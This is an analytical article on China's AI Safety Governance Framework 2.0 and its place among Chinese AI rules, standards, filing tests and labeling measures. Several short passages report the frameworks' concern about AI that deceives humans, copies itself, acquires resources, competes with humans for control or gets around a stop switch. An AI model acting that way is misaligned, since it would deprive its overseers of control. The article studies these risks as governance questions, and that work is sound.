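# China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and its place among Chinese AI rules and standards

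## Chinese AI rules and standards before the framework, 2022 to 2024

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is a technical document that classifies the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes ways to reduce them. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released it on 15 September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The framework is not binding, but readers dispute its legal status because the CAC also issues binding AI rules and because following an earlier TC260 document of the same kind had become, in practice, one of the requirements for launching a chatbot in China.

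From 2022 to 2024, China had no general AI law. It had three binding rules, each covering one family of technology, with standards and technical documents beneath them.

### The ranks of Chinese instruments

Chinese rules and standards differ in who issues them and what happens to a company that ignores them. The table lists them from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Issuer | Consequence of a breach |
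|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Penalties under the law itself, up to criminal liability |
| State Council regulation | State Council (the cabinet) | Penalties under the regulation or the law above it |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies, including the CAC | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, modest fines; heavier penalties through higher laws |
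| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorizes | Ban on sale or supply; civil, administrative and sometimes criminal liability |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | None by itself |
| Guidance technical document (GB/Z) | Standardization Administration of China | None by itself |
| TC260 technical document | TC260 | None by itself |

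The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the order of the top three. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) describes this law as having "semi-constitutional status". All three AI rules of 2022 and 2023 are departmental rules, which Article 91 requires to implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Without a basis in one of these, a ministry may not use a rule to add to anyone's obligations or to enlarge its own powers. When a subject falls to several ministries, Article 92 requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule. The AI rules are joint rules, each with three to seven signatures. The State Council can modify or annul any departmental rule it finds inappropriate.

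Standards come under a different statute, the *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), translated by SESEC, a European project that posts a standards expert to China. Mandatory standards cover health, safety, national security, the environment and basic economic and social management, and nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails them. Even so, Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that a mandatory standard is not law, because it contains technical requirements rather than rights or duties, and its force comes from the law that requires companies to follow it. If they are right, readers cannot judge a standard's legal force from its text alone.

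Companies may ignore a recommended standard, with some exceptions. A company that publicly declares it follows one becomes liable in civil law if its products or services fall short. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Measures for the Administration of National Standards* (2022) also encourage the use of recommended standards in government procurement and public services. A law or rule can also give a standard force by citing it, though this seems uncommon. Xi and Liu (2026) reviewed China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and departmental rules and found few such citations, most of them to a handful of mandatory standards.

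Guidance technical documents cover technology that is still changing too fast for a standard. SESEC's *Revision "Administrative Provisions on National Standardization Guiding Technical Document" Published* (2025) summarizes the rules of April 2025. Under these rules, a simple majority of the voting committee members can pass a guidance document, while a national standard needs two thirds. Drafters have 12 months, compared with 18 for a recommended standard. The cover shows a publication date but no implementation date, because there is nothing to implement. Some of these documents may later become national standards. *Measures for Local Standardization Guidance Technical Documents* (2022), from Shanghai's market regulator, forbids the local version from creating rights or duties.

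A TC260 technical document sits outside even this series. The committee issues it under its own number, without a GB code. The *Working Procedures for Technical Documents* (2025) of a sister committee, the National Data Standardization Technical Committee, gives some idea of what such documents are for, though TC260 need not work in the same way. It describes them as guides for fast-moving fields. Drafters normally finish within a year, the public normally gets 30 days to comment, and the data committee may put forward a mature text as a national standard.

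### The CAC, TC260 and CNCERT/CC

The CAC is both a state regulator and a Party office. It shares its staff and leadership with the office of the Communist Party's central commission for cybersecurity. The commission began in 2014 as a "leading group", and DigiChina's *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* reported that it became a full commission in 2018. The first two AI rules assign the CAC to coordinate the other ministries.

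The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) formally belongs to the Standardization Administration, not the CAC. Such committees consist of interested parties. They draft recommended standards for the Standardization Administration and mandatory ones for whichever ministry requests them, and they cannot fine or license anybody. But the CAC has long taken an interest in their work. In August 2016 the Party commission's office issued the 19-article *Several Opinions on Strengthening National Network Security Standardization*.

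CNCERT/CC is the national computer emergency response center, which monitors networks and coordinates the response to attacks. The 2018 reorganization of Party and state moved the center that runs it from the industry ministry to the commission's office, and so under the CAC. CNCERT/CC also helps write standards. It is listed second, after the China Electronics Standardization Institute, among the drafters of TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The other drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies that would have to pass the document's tests, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu AI.

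### Three binding rules

The algorithm recommendation provisions came first, taking effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC issued them with the ministries for industry and public security and the market regulator. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Translation*, give the text in English. Article 2 covers any online service in mainland China that uses algorithms to personalize, rank, filter or generate information, or to dispatch work, so the provisions apply to delivery platforms as well as news feeds. Providers must explain the basic workings of their algorithms to users (Article 16) and let them switch recommendations off (Article 17). They may not design models that lead users into addiction or overspending (Article 8), or charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits (Article 21). For many breaches, where no higher law sets a penalty, Article 31 provides for a warning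 and an order to correct. If the company refuses or the case is grave, it provides for a suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is trivial for a large platform, so the suspension is the more serious threat.

Deep synthesis is the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes, including deepfakes. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the *Provisions for the Administration of Deep Synthesis in Connection with Internet Information* (2022) with the industry and public security ministries, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has a translation titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Providers must verify users' real identities (Article 9) and review what users enter and what the system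 produces (Article 10). If a service offers to edit faces or voices, the provider must prompt users to get the consent of the person concerned (Article 14). Articles 16 and 17 introduced two kinds of marking, an unobtrusive one on all generated content and a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public. The CAC's 2025 labeling measures built on them. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove the marks. The provisions set no fines of their own, but Article 22 refers to other laws and calls for heavier penalties where the consequences are serious.

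Seven bodies signed the third rule, the generative AI interim measures, on 10 July 2023: the CAC, the planning commission, four ministries (education, science, industry and public security) and the broadcasting regulator. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains an English text. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values", keep out content that other laws prohibit, and take steps against discrimination. Article 7 requires training data to come from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and, where it includes personal information, rest on consent or another legal ground. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as a producer of online content, which is a heavier burden than a platform bears for hosting what others write. Article 14 requires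 the provider to stop and remove illegal content, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter. Penalties again come from higher laws. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows warnings, orders to correct and, if the provider refuses or the case is serious, suspension of the service.

Article 2 of the interim measures exempts any company, university or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, however capable the model. A bank can give its staff an internal assistant, and a laboratory can train a frontier model, without being subject to the measures until the public gets access. Access through a programming interface counts as providing a service (Article 22), so the measures still cover a developer if another company runs the chat interface. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC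 can have other agencies take "technical measures" (Article 20), which in China generally means blocking.

### Filing and security assessment

All three rules share a mechanism that applies to services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", a phrase also used in a 2018 regulation on forums, blogs, chat groups, live streams and similar channels.

The provider first assesses the security of its own service, as Article 27 of the algorithm provisions and Article 17 of the interim measures require. Within ten working days of starting the service, the deadline in Article 24 of the algorithm provisions, it must use the CAC's online filing system to submit its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish. The national or provincial CAC office has 30 working days to respond. If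 the materials are complete, the office must grant the filing, publish it and issue a number, which the provider displays on its site or app with a link to the public entry. If they are incomplete, the office refuses the filing and explains why. The provider must update any changed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service. Authorities can also assess the service themselves and set a deadline for fixing problems (Article 28). A company that files false materials loses the filing and, in serious cases, faces suspension and the same fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

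Article 19 of the deep synthesis provisions, in the translation that CYRILLA hosts, uses the filing procedure in the algorithm provisions and extends it to firms that supply the technology behind a service. Article 13 requires app stores to verify a service's assessment and filing and to act against apps that break the rules.

On paper, the algorithm filing is a notification after launch, and officials check only that the file is complete. The CAC's practice for generative AI was stricter. It also ran a separate filing process for the generative service itself, which companies completed through the provincial office before opening to the public, and officials reviewed the substance of the safety assessment. Article 17 of the interim measures calls for an assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" but gives no test, threshold or method.

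### TC260-003 and its tests

TC260 filled the gap on 29 February 2024 by publishing TC260-003. Chapter 4 states that the document "supports" the interim measures and that providers going through filing should assess themselves using the method in Chapter 9 and submit the report. SESEC (2024) therefore read it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment.

The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist core values (8 risks), discrimination (9), commercial violations (5), violations of other people's rights (7), and failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive uses such as medical information (2). Companies may not train on a source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* reported that the October 2023 draft already had this threshold. Companies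 also need a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of test questions.

| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, with keywords and classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Model answers, in three rounds (by hand, by keyword, by classifier) | At least 1,000 questions per round, from a bank of 2,000 or more | At least 90% acceptable in each round |
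| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | No more than 5% refused |

A developer cannot pass the test in the last row by training the model to decline everything political, because the questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. The thresholds also allow some leeway. In a round of 1,000 answers, 100 may be bad. The pass marks use the word "shall", but most of the minimum sizes for keywords and question banks use "should", and under Chapter 9 a shortfall on a recommended item does not affect the overall result. A company that misses a requirement can either prove that another measure achieves the same safety effect or describe how it will comply later.

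Under Chapter 4, providers should also watch for AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. These risks go well beyond content control, and the document contains no tests for them.

TC260-003 sets no penalties, and the interim measures could not have cited it because they were issued earlier. It had force in practice because of the filing process. The interim measures, which were binding, required an assessment, TC260-003 provided the only detailed method, and the office that received the assessment report decided whether the service could go ahead. A company could legally use another method, but it would have had to persuade a regulator whose own technical center had helped write TC260-003.

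Some of TC260-003 goes beyond interpreting the interim measures. Article 7 of the measures requires foundation models to have "lawful sources". Section 6 of TC260-003 adds the condition that a provider building on another company's model must use one that has itself gone through filing, which in effect kept unfiled foreign models out of public Chinese products. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry would have needed a basis in higher law to impose this duty through a departmental rule. Article 91 does not apply to TC260-003 because the document is not formally binding. A recommended national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

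### Launching a chatbot in mid-2024

Suppose a company in mid-2024 wanted to offer the public a text chatbot built on another firm's model and fine-tuned on the company's own data. All three rules would have applied, and the company would have followed roughly these steps.

1. It checked whether it was covered. Public access in mainland China brought it under Article 2 of the interim measures, a binding rule. An assistant for its own staff would have been exempt.
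2. It chose a foundation model. The rule required a lawful source. The technical document narrowed the choice to models already on file.
3. It prepared its training data. Consent and respect for intellectual property came from the rule, the 5 percent limit and the sampling of 4,000 items from the technical document.
4. It built the keyword library and the question banks, and ran the tests on answers and refusals. Every number here came from the technical document.
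5. It wrote the assessment report. The duty to assess came from Article 17 of the interim measures. The format came from the technical document, which for an in-house assessment also wants the signatures of the legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legality.
6. It submitted the report to the provincial CAC office for the generative AI filing and registered its algorithm in the online system. Algorithm filing was a duty under the rules. The review before launch was the CAC's administrative practice.
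7. It opened the service with its filing number on display, identity checks for users, a label telling them that a machine was generating the text, and a channel for complaints. All of these came from binding rules.
8. It kept watch afterwards. The interim measures required it to remove illegal content, correct the model and report. The technical document told it when to cut off a user: after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row, or five in one day.

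## Version 1.0, the standards plan and the labeling rules, 2024 to 2025

TC260 released the first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, about six months after it published the chatbot tests in TC260-003. The CAC scheduled the release for the country's annual cybersecurity awareness week, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework covered all of AI, whereas TC260-003 covered only generative services open to the public, but it had no thresholds, tests or pass marks.

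### Framework 1.0

According to its opening paragraph, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international AI policy, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. Other features also reflect this diplomatic purpose: TC260 supplied its own English version, one of the ten governance measures supports a UN institution for AI, and the list of risks includes "certain countries" using export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. For companies, the framework is what the lawyer Liza Mark calls "non-binding yet helpful guidance" in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), and it sets no penalties.

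Framework 1.0 has two top-level categories of risk, though some commentators count three. The headings in Section 3 and the summary table at the end both divide risks into those inherent in the technology and those in its applications. One level down, the inherent risks fall into three groups and the application risks into four, and the seven groups together contain 26 risks. The summary table pairs each risk with one or more technical countermeasures.

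| Category | Group | Risks | One example | Its paired countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | 6 | False output presented as fact | Better explainability and secure development standards |
| Inherent | Data | 4 | Careless annotation of training data | Accurate, diverse data from legitimate sources |
| Inherent | AI systems | 3 | Disrupted supply of chips and software | Attention to supply chain security, prompt repair of flaws |
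| Applications | Cyberspace | 5 | Unlabeled output that misleads people | Protection of the model against tampering |
| Applications | Real world | 3 | Help with making weapons | Removal of features open to abuse, tracing of end use |
| Applications | Cognitive | 2 | Fake news used in "cognitive warfare" | Detection of false output, limits on profiling users |
| Applications | Ethical | 3 | AI escaping human control | Emergency controls in key sectors |

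Some of the table's pairings of risks and clauses fit poorly. The risk that viewers cannot tell a video is synthetic is paired with protecting models against tampering, which does not help those viewers. The framework has a clause on labeling outputs clearly, but the table pairs it with software defects and backdoors. For loss of control, the framework describes AI that acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize power. The paired clause calls for government departments and critical infrastructure to have emergency measures ready, but does not cover how a developer would find out whether a model can do these things.

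Some of the governance measures are more concrete, and several propose future regulation. Measure 5.1 would grade AI systems by risk and register those whose computing and reasoning capacity passes a threshold, though TC260 did not specify the threshold. The filing system at the time depended instead on whether a service could influence public opinion. Measure 5.2 calls for "standards and regulations on AI output labeling". The last part of the framework advises developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public. For example, a hospital or power company should be able to return quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

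### The AI Safety Standards System

TC260 next drafted a standards plan, the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, and opened it for comment from 26 January to 21 February 2025. SESEC (2025) reported that the plan is meant to support the framework's implementation and that its first annex matches standards to the framework's three groups of inherent risks and four groups of application risks.

Three standards from 2025 show how a general risk became a detailed requirement:

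- **Careless annotation.** The framework blames incomplete guidelines, incapable annotators and errors. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025, has chapters on annotation rules, on annotators and on the platforms they use. It came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.
- **Harmful content.** GB/T 45654-2025, the successor to TC260-003, has the same two dates. It sets limits on illegal material in training data and in a model's answers.
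- **Unlabeled output.** GB 45438-2025 prescribes the size, position and format of labels. It came out on 28 February 2025 and took effect on 1 September. Of the three, only this standard is mandatory.

TC260 was working on AI security standards before the plan. By SESEC's count, it had already published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three implementation guides when the consultation opened, less than five months after the framework's release, and had eight more documents in progress. Drafters have 18 months for a recommended standard, so most of the 12 were almost certainly under way before September 2024. TC260 also had a draft of GB/T 45654 ready in May 2024. The plan arranged existing projects in the framework's order and showed where gaps remained. Technical standards plans that winter included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*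 (2025).

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which the CAC's Party office co-signed, cover the whole AI industry, from chips to smart farming, and aim for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. Safety and governance are the last of their seven parts, whereas TC260's plan deals only with safety and follows a list of risks.

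### How labeling became mandatory

Chinese rules required labels on synthetic media long before the framework. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) starts with a 2019 regulation on online audio and video, which required prominent labels on inauthentic recordings made with deep learning. The algorithm provisions then required platforms to add any missing label before distributing synthetic content, and the deep synthesis provisions added the hidden and visible marks. In August 2023, TC260 published a practice guide on applying these marks, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023).

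These rules left companies to decide how large a label should be and what a hidden mark should contain. Xinhua's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024) announced on 14 September that the CAC had proposed measures to address both points, with comments due by 14 October. A draft mandatory standard came out for comment at the same time, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*.

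The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator adopted the final text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) on 7 March 2025 and published it a week later. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard GB 45438-2025, *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025).

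The standard sets out how those covered by the measures must label content. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, calls the measures a "normative document" in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026). Chinese officials use this term for administrative texts that rank below departmental rules. The measures therefore set no penalties of their own, and Article 13 leaves violations to existing laws and rules. Article 11 requires companies to follow mandatory national standards, so a company that makes its labels too small breaches both the measures and the standard. The CAC's Party office proposed the standard and manages it, so the same organization is responsible for both texts.

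### Labels and duties

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. An implicit label sits in the file's data, where people are unlikely to notice it. Services that generate content must put an implicit label in the metadata of every file. They must also add an explicit label where the content could confuse or mislead the public, which is the test in Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions. This condition excludes little in practice, because the standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and the generation of images, music and video, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

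Explicit labels vary by medium. Text can carry a short notice or a small raised "AI". Images need a notice at an edge or corner, in characters whose height is at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side. Audio can open with a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI", and a chat window can display a permanent line of text. The implicit label is a metadata field named "AIGC" that records whether the content is AI-generated, the company that produced it, the platform that last distributed it, and a reference number from each. The measures encourage digital watermarks but do not require them. According to Yu, watermarking was too complex for many small and medium-sized platforms.

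A service may supply a file without the explicit label if the user requests such a file. It must first make clear in the user agreement that the duty to label passes to the user, and must keep logs for at least six months. The implicit label stays in the file. App stores must ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labeling materials. Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

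Platforms that distribute content sort it by the evidence available:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| An implicit label that identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No implicit label, but the uploader declares the content AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No implicit label or declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

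Suppose a user asks a text-to-video app for a clip of a flooded subway station, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high. The app must put a notice such as "AI-generated" at an edge or corner of the opening frame, in characters at least 54 pixels high, and show it for at least two seconds. It also writes the value 1, its own name or code, and a unique number for the clip in the metadata. The downloaded file must contain both the visible notice and the metadata.

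The user then posts the video on a short-video platform and declares that AI made it. The platform reads the metadata, finds the value 1 and adds a conspicuous notice next to the video. It also adds its own name and reference number to the metadata. If someone reposts the video elsewhere, the next platform's details replace those of the first. Investigators can use the metadata to trace the video to the app that made it and the platform that last carried it, but not to any platforms in between. Yu explains that a full record of every platform would have cost too much to store and process.

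A screen recording of the clip does not carry over the original metadata. If the user posts one and declares that it is AI-generated, the platform marks the video as possible AI output. If the user does not declare it but the platform detects the notice in the corner, it marks the video as suspected AI output. If the user also crops out the notice and the platform finds no other trace, the video appears without a label. In that case the user has broken Article 10, but whether the platform has done anything wrong depends on how one reads its duty to detect.

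Article 6 of the labeling measures requires platforms to check metadata, but for suspected content it only prescribes what to do once a platform has detected something. Neither the measures nor the standard sets a minimum detection rate. The text fits Yu's reading, that the system does not make detection mandatory because platforms differ in their ability to do it, better than OCPL's statement that platforms "must actively detect" AI content.

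Evidence from the first ten months suggests that labeling works well when content is generated and much less well once it is distributed. Yu reported in February 2026 that the main generating services had labeled more than 150 billion items, while the main distribution platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Most chatbot answers never reach a public platform, so the gap between the figures is not a failure rate. But OCPL still found many clearly synthetic videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in June 2026, and sellers on Taobao offered to remove watermarks. Dreamina, an image and video service owned by ByteDance, gave paying customers files without a visible mark, which the rules allow if the service follows the procedure for such requests. Platforms also labeled human work as AI-generated, and some artists began streaming themselves at work to prove that they had drawn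 their own pictures.

### Did the framework produce the labeling rules?

Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that version 2.0 of the framework may serve as "a foundation for future policy thinking". The labeling proposal in version 1.0 is an early test of this idea, because it became binding within a year. The final labeling measures are also worded similarly to the proposal. Measure 5.2 of the framework calls for explicit and implicit labels at the source, along transmission paths and in distribution channels, and the final measures place duties on the services, platforms and app stores at those points.

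The framework is very unlikely to have caused the labeling rules. The CAC released its draft rules with a draft technical standard five days after the framework, so officials must have been working on both for some time. Most of the content was even older. Conventus Law linked the draft's implicit labels to Article 16 of the deep synthesis provisions, and Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content* (2025) described the final texts as implementing duties in the three existing rules.

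The CAC's own account is similar. Article 1 of the measures names the Cybersecurity Law and the three earlier rules as their basis, but not the framework. The omission alone proves little, since drafters would hardly cite a non-binding document as a legal basis. But the CAC could have mentioned the framework in its March 2025 press statement, reprinted by zgm.cn (2025), and instead wrote that the measures refine the labeling requirements of earlier departmental rules. Yu's history of the system, written almost a year later for a general audience, traces it through the same rules and does not mention the framework either.

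More plausibly, the CAC already planned to regulate labels, and TC260, working under its guidance, included the plan in the framework. Measure 5.2 still gave companies that read it on 9 September 2024 good notice of what the CAC would require a year later, though not of the details that would cost money, such as metadata fields and minimum sizes.

### TC260-003 becomes a national standard

TC260 based GB/T 45654-2025 directly on its technical document TC260-003, keeping the 31 risks and most of the thresholds. Both are meant to support filing. The main changes are in the requirements around the tests.

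| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Building on another company's model | Only a model that has gone through filing | No such condition in the chapter on models |
| Cutting off users who enter illegal or unhealthy material | After three inputs in a row or five in a day | After a number that the provider sets and announces |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | No separate section | Keyword checks, safety logs and security updates |
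| Deception, self-copying and help with weapons | Providers should watch for them | No counterpart in the main chapters |

The first change removed the condition that went furthest beyond the interim measures. This did not necessarily open the market to unfiled foreign models, because the CAC can still ask about the underlying model when it reviews a filing. The last change went against the direction of Framework 1.0, which had listed loss of control and weapons as risks. The standard that companies use to prepare for filing concentrates on content, data and ordinary security.

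The standard also gives assessors much more detailed instructions. They sample at least 1,000 items from the training data a company collected itself and look for a record of each item's source. They then check 100 of these for material that the owner had barred others from collecting. CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the standard, noted that the final version is much more detailed than an earlier draft on preventing the unauthorized use of personal information and copyrighted works in training data. It doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers were competing fiercely and replacing their models quickly.

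## Version 2.0 and the AI Plus policy, August and September 2025

On 26 August 2025, six days before the labeling measures took effect, the State Council published AI Plus, a policy for spreading AI through the economy, society and government. TC260 released version 2.0 of its safety framework on 15 September. AI Plus gives little space to risk, while Framework 2.0 is almost entirely about it.

### The AI Plus opinions

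The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is a type of policy document called "opinions", not a State Council regulation. It is addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, and contains no penalties and no direct duties for companies. Article 91 of the Legislation Law does not list opinions among the texts that a departmental rule may implement, so a ministry that wanted to force companies to act on AI Plus would probably need another legal basis.

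OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* argues that such opinions work in practice as directives, and that the authorities expect ministries, companies and research institutes to comply. This is convincing for ministries, which answer to the State Council, but the pressure on private companies is less direct. A company that ignores AI Plus breaks no law, though it may miss out on the public funding, state investment and government procurement for AI that the policy promises to increase.

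The policy covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its target is for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council did not define the rate, which leaves officials some freedom in how they report progress.

Safety is the last of the policy's 14 points. It covers opaque models, hallucinations and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, risk warnings, emergency response and "categorized and graded management". Point 13 tells officials to "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI" and to improve the systems for security assessment and filing, but it sets no date and does not mention a general AI law. The call for faster work on standards is in point 10, which is about making AI applications easier to develop, so the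 State Council presented standards mainly as a way to help industry.

### Did Framework 2.0 implement AI Plus?

The CAC's release announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, links the framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention AI Plus. The dates also make it unlikely that TC260 wrote version 2.0 to carry out the policy. The framework came out twenty days after the policy, which is very little time to write a text with so many contributors, although the drafters may have known the policy was coming.

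The two documents overlap on risk grading and emergency response, but both ideas are older. TC260 had already proposed grading in Framework 1.0. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that President Xi called for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The overlap most likely arose because the State Council and TC260 drew on the same earlier policy and shared the aim of spreading AI widely while keeping it under control.

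The AI Plus policy and Framework 2.0 differ in emphasis on open-source AI and companionship apps. The State Council's policy calls for more of both, and even encourages universities to give course credit for open-source contributions, while Framework 2.0 warns about their risks.

### Authorship and legal status

Version 2.0 was released at the main forum of the national cybersecurity week in Kunming, according to Jiang (2025), *New AI safety governance framework unveiled*, in the state newspaper China Daily. CNCERT/CC, the emergency response center under the CAC, organized the drafting. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework's acknowledgments include influential technical bodies close to the government, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. As with TC260-003, some of the companies the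 document advises helped to write it.

The CAC's announcement calls Framework 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260. Foreign and Chinese researchers agree that it was not binding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, lists it among voluntary guidance for policymakers and organizations.

TC260-003 had the same formal status as Framework 2.0, but the filing process gave it force, and the framework had no comparable procedure. A company preparing to file in September 2025 still tested its model against TC260-003, and none of the binding AI rules required the company to report how it followed the framework.

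### What changed from version 1.0

The drafters said in the preface that they issued the new edition because AI had progressed "beyond expectation", according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). They cited powerful reasoning models, and small, capable open-source models that had made AI much easier to deploy.

Version 2.0 kept the main parts of version 1.0: principles, risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures and safety guidelines. The guidelines changed most in form. Version 1.0 had separate advice for developers, service providers and users, whereas version 2.0 arranged its advice by stage, from research through deployment and operation to use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in this part. The guidelines recommend that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that companies check outside tools for vulnerabilities before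 deployment. During operation, companies should keep logs, watermark output, and advise users against entering sensitive data or relying on the system too much.

TC260 also added a third category of risk. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives the three as:

- **Inherent risks**, which come from the technology itself, such as flaws in algorithms or data.
- **Application risks**, which come from how people use it, such as deepfakes used for fraud.
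- **Derivative risks**, which are the wider effects of mass adoption on jobs, energy, education, research and social order.

The third category's heading was new, but some of its content came from Version 1.0, which already contained a vague sentence about AI changing traditional views of employment, fertility and education. Version 2.0 kept a form of that sentence and added a much plainer one, that AI reduces the value of labor and causes a marked fall in demand for traditional work. It also added the strain that data centers put on electricity, land and water.

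### Loss of control, weapons and open-weight models

Framework 2.0 added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and recommended a control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". Framework 2.0 said that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. For "extreme situations", it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" to halt a system at once.

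The stop switch in version 2.0 went further than the emergency measures in version 1.0, but it only helps if someone knows when to use it and the system cannot get around it. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model crosses a set threshold. A voluntary framework published by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI in July 2025 already worked roughly this way, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

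Framework 2.0 warns that models learn from broad datasets that may include basic nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge. It also warns that terrorists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it composes an answer. One of its countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. This does not solve the retrieval problem, because a model can look up a document that was never in its training data.

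Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. A flaw in a popular base model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain the model for their own purposes. The framework's only proposed countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find "unsatisfying". This does not address criminal use, because criminals will not assess their own models.

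Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The comparison fits the advice on logs, rollbacks and outside tools much better than the advice on extreme risks, which gave developers little they could act on.

### Risk grading

Framework 1.0 had proposed grading AI systems but did not explain how. Version 2.0 graded risks by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. It set five risk levels, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

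Suppose an office of 20 people uses a language model to tidy its meeting notes, and a hospital chain uses the same model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Both uses involve the same level of intelligence, but the hospitals' use is more sensitive and affects far more people, so it should receive a higher grade. The registration threshold proposed in version 1.0 would have applied equally to both, because it depended on computing and reasoning capacity.

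Grading by use is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a laboratory that publishes a model cannot know who will use it, for what purpose, or on what scale.

The EU's AI Act also sorts AI into tiers, including prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk, as ISACA's *Navigating Global AI Governance* describes. A system's tier determines what its provider must do. Framework 2.0's levels had no legal consequences, so a company that placed its own product at the fourth level did not have to file anything or notify anyone. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic".

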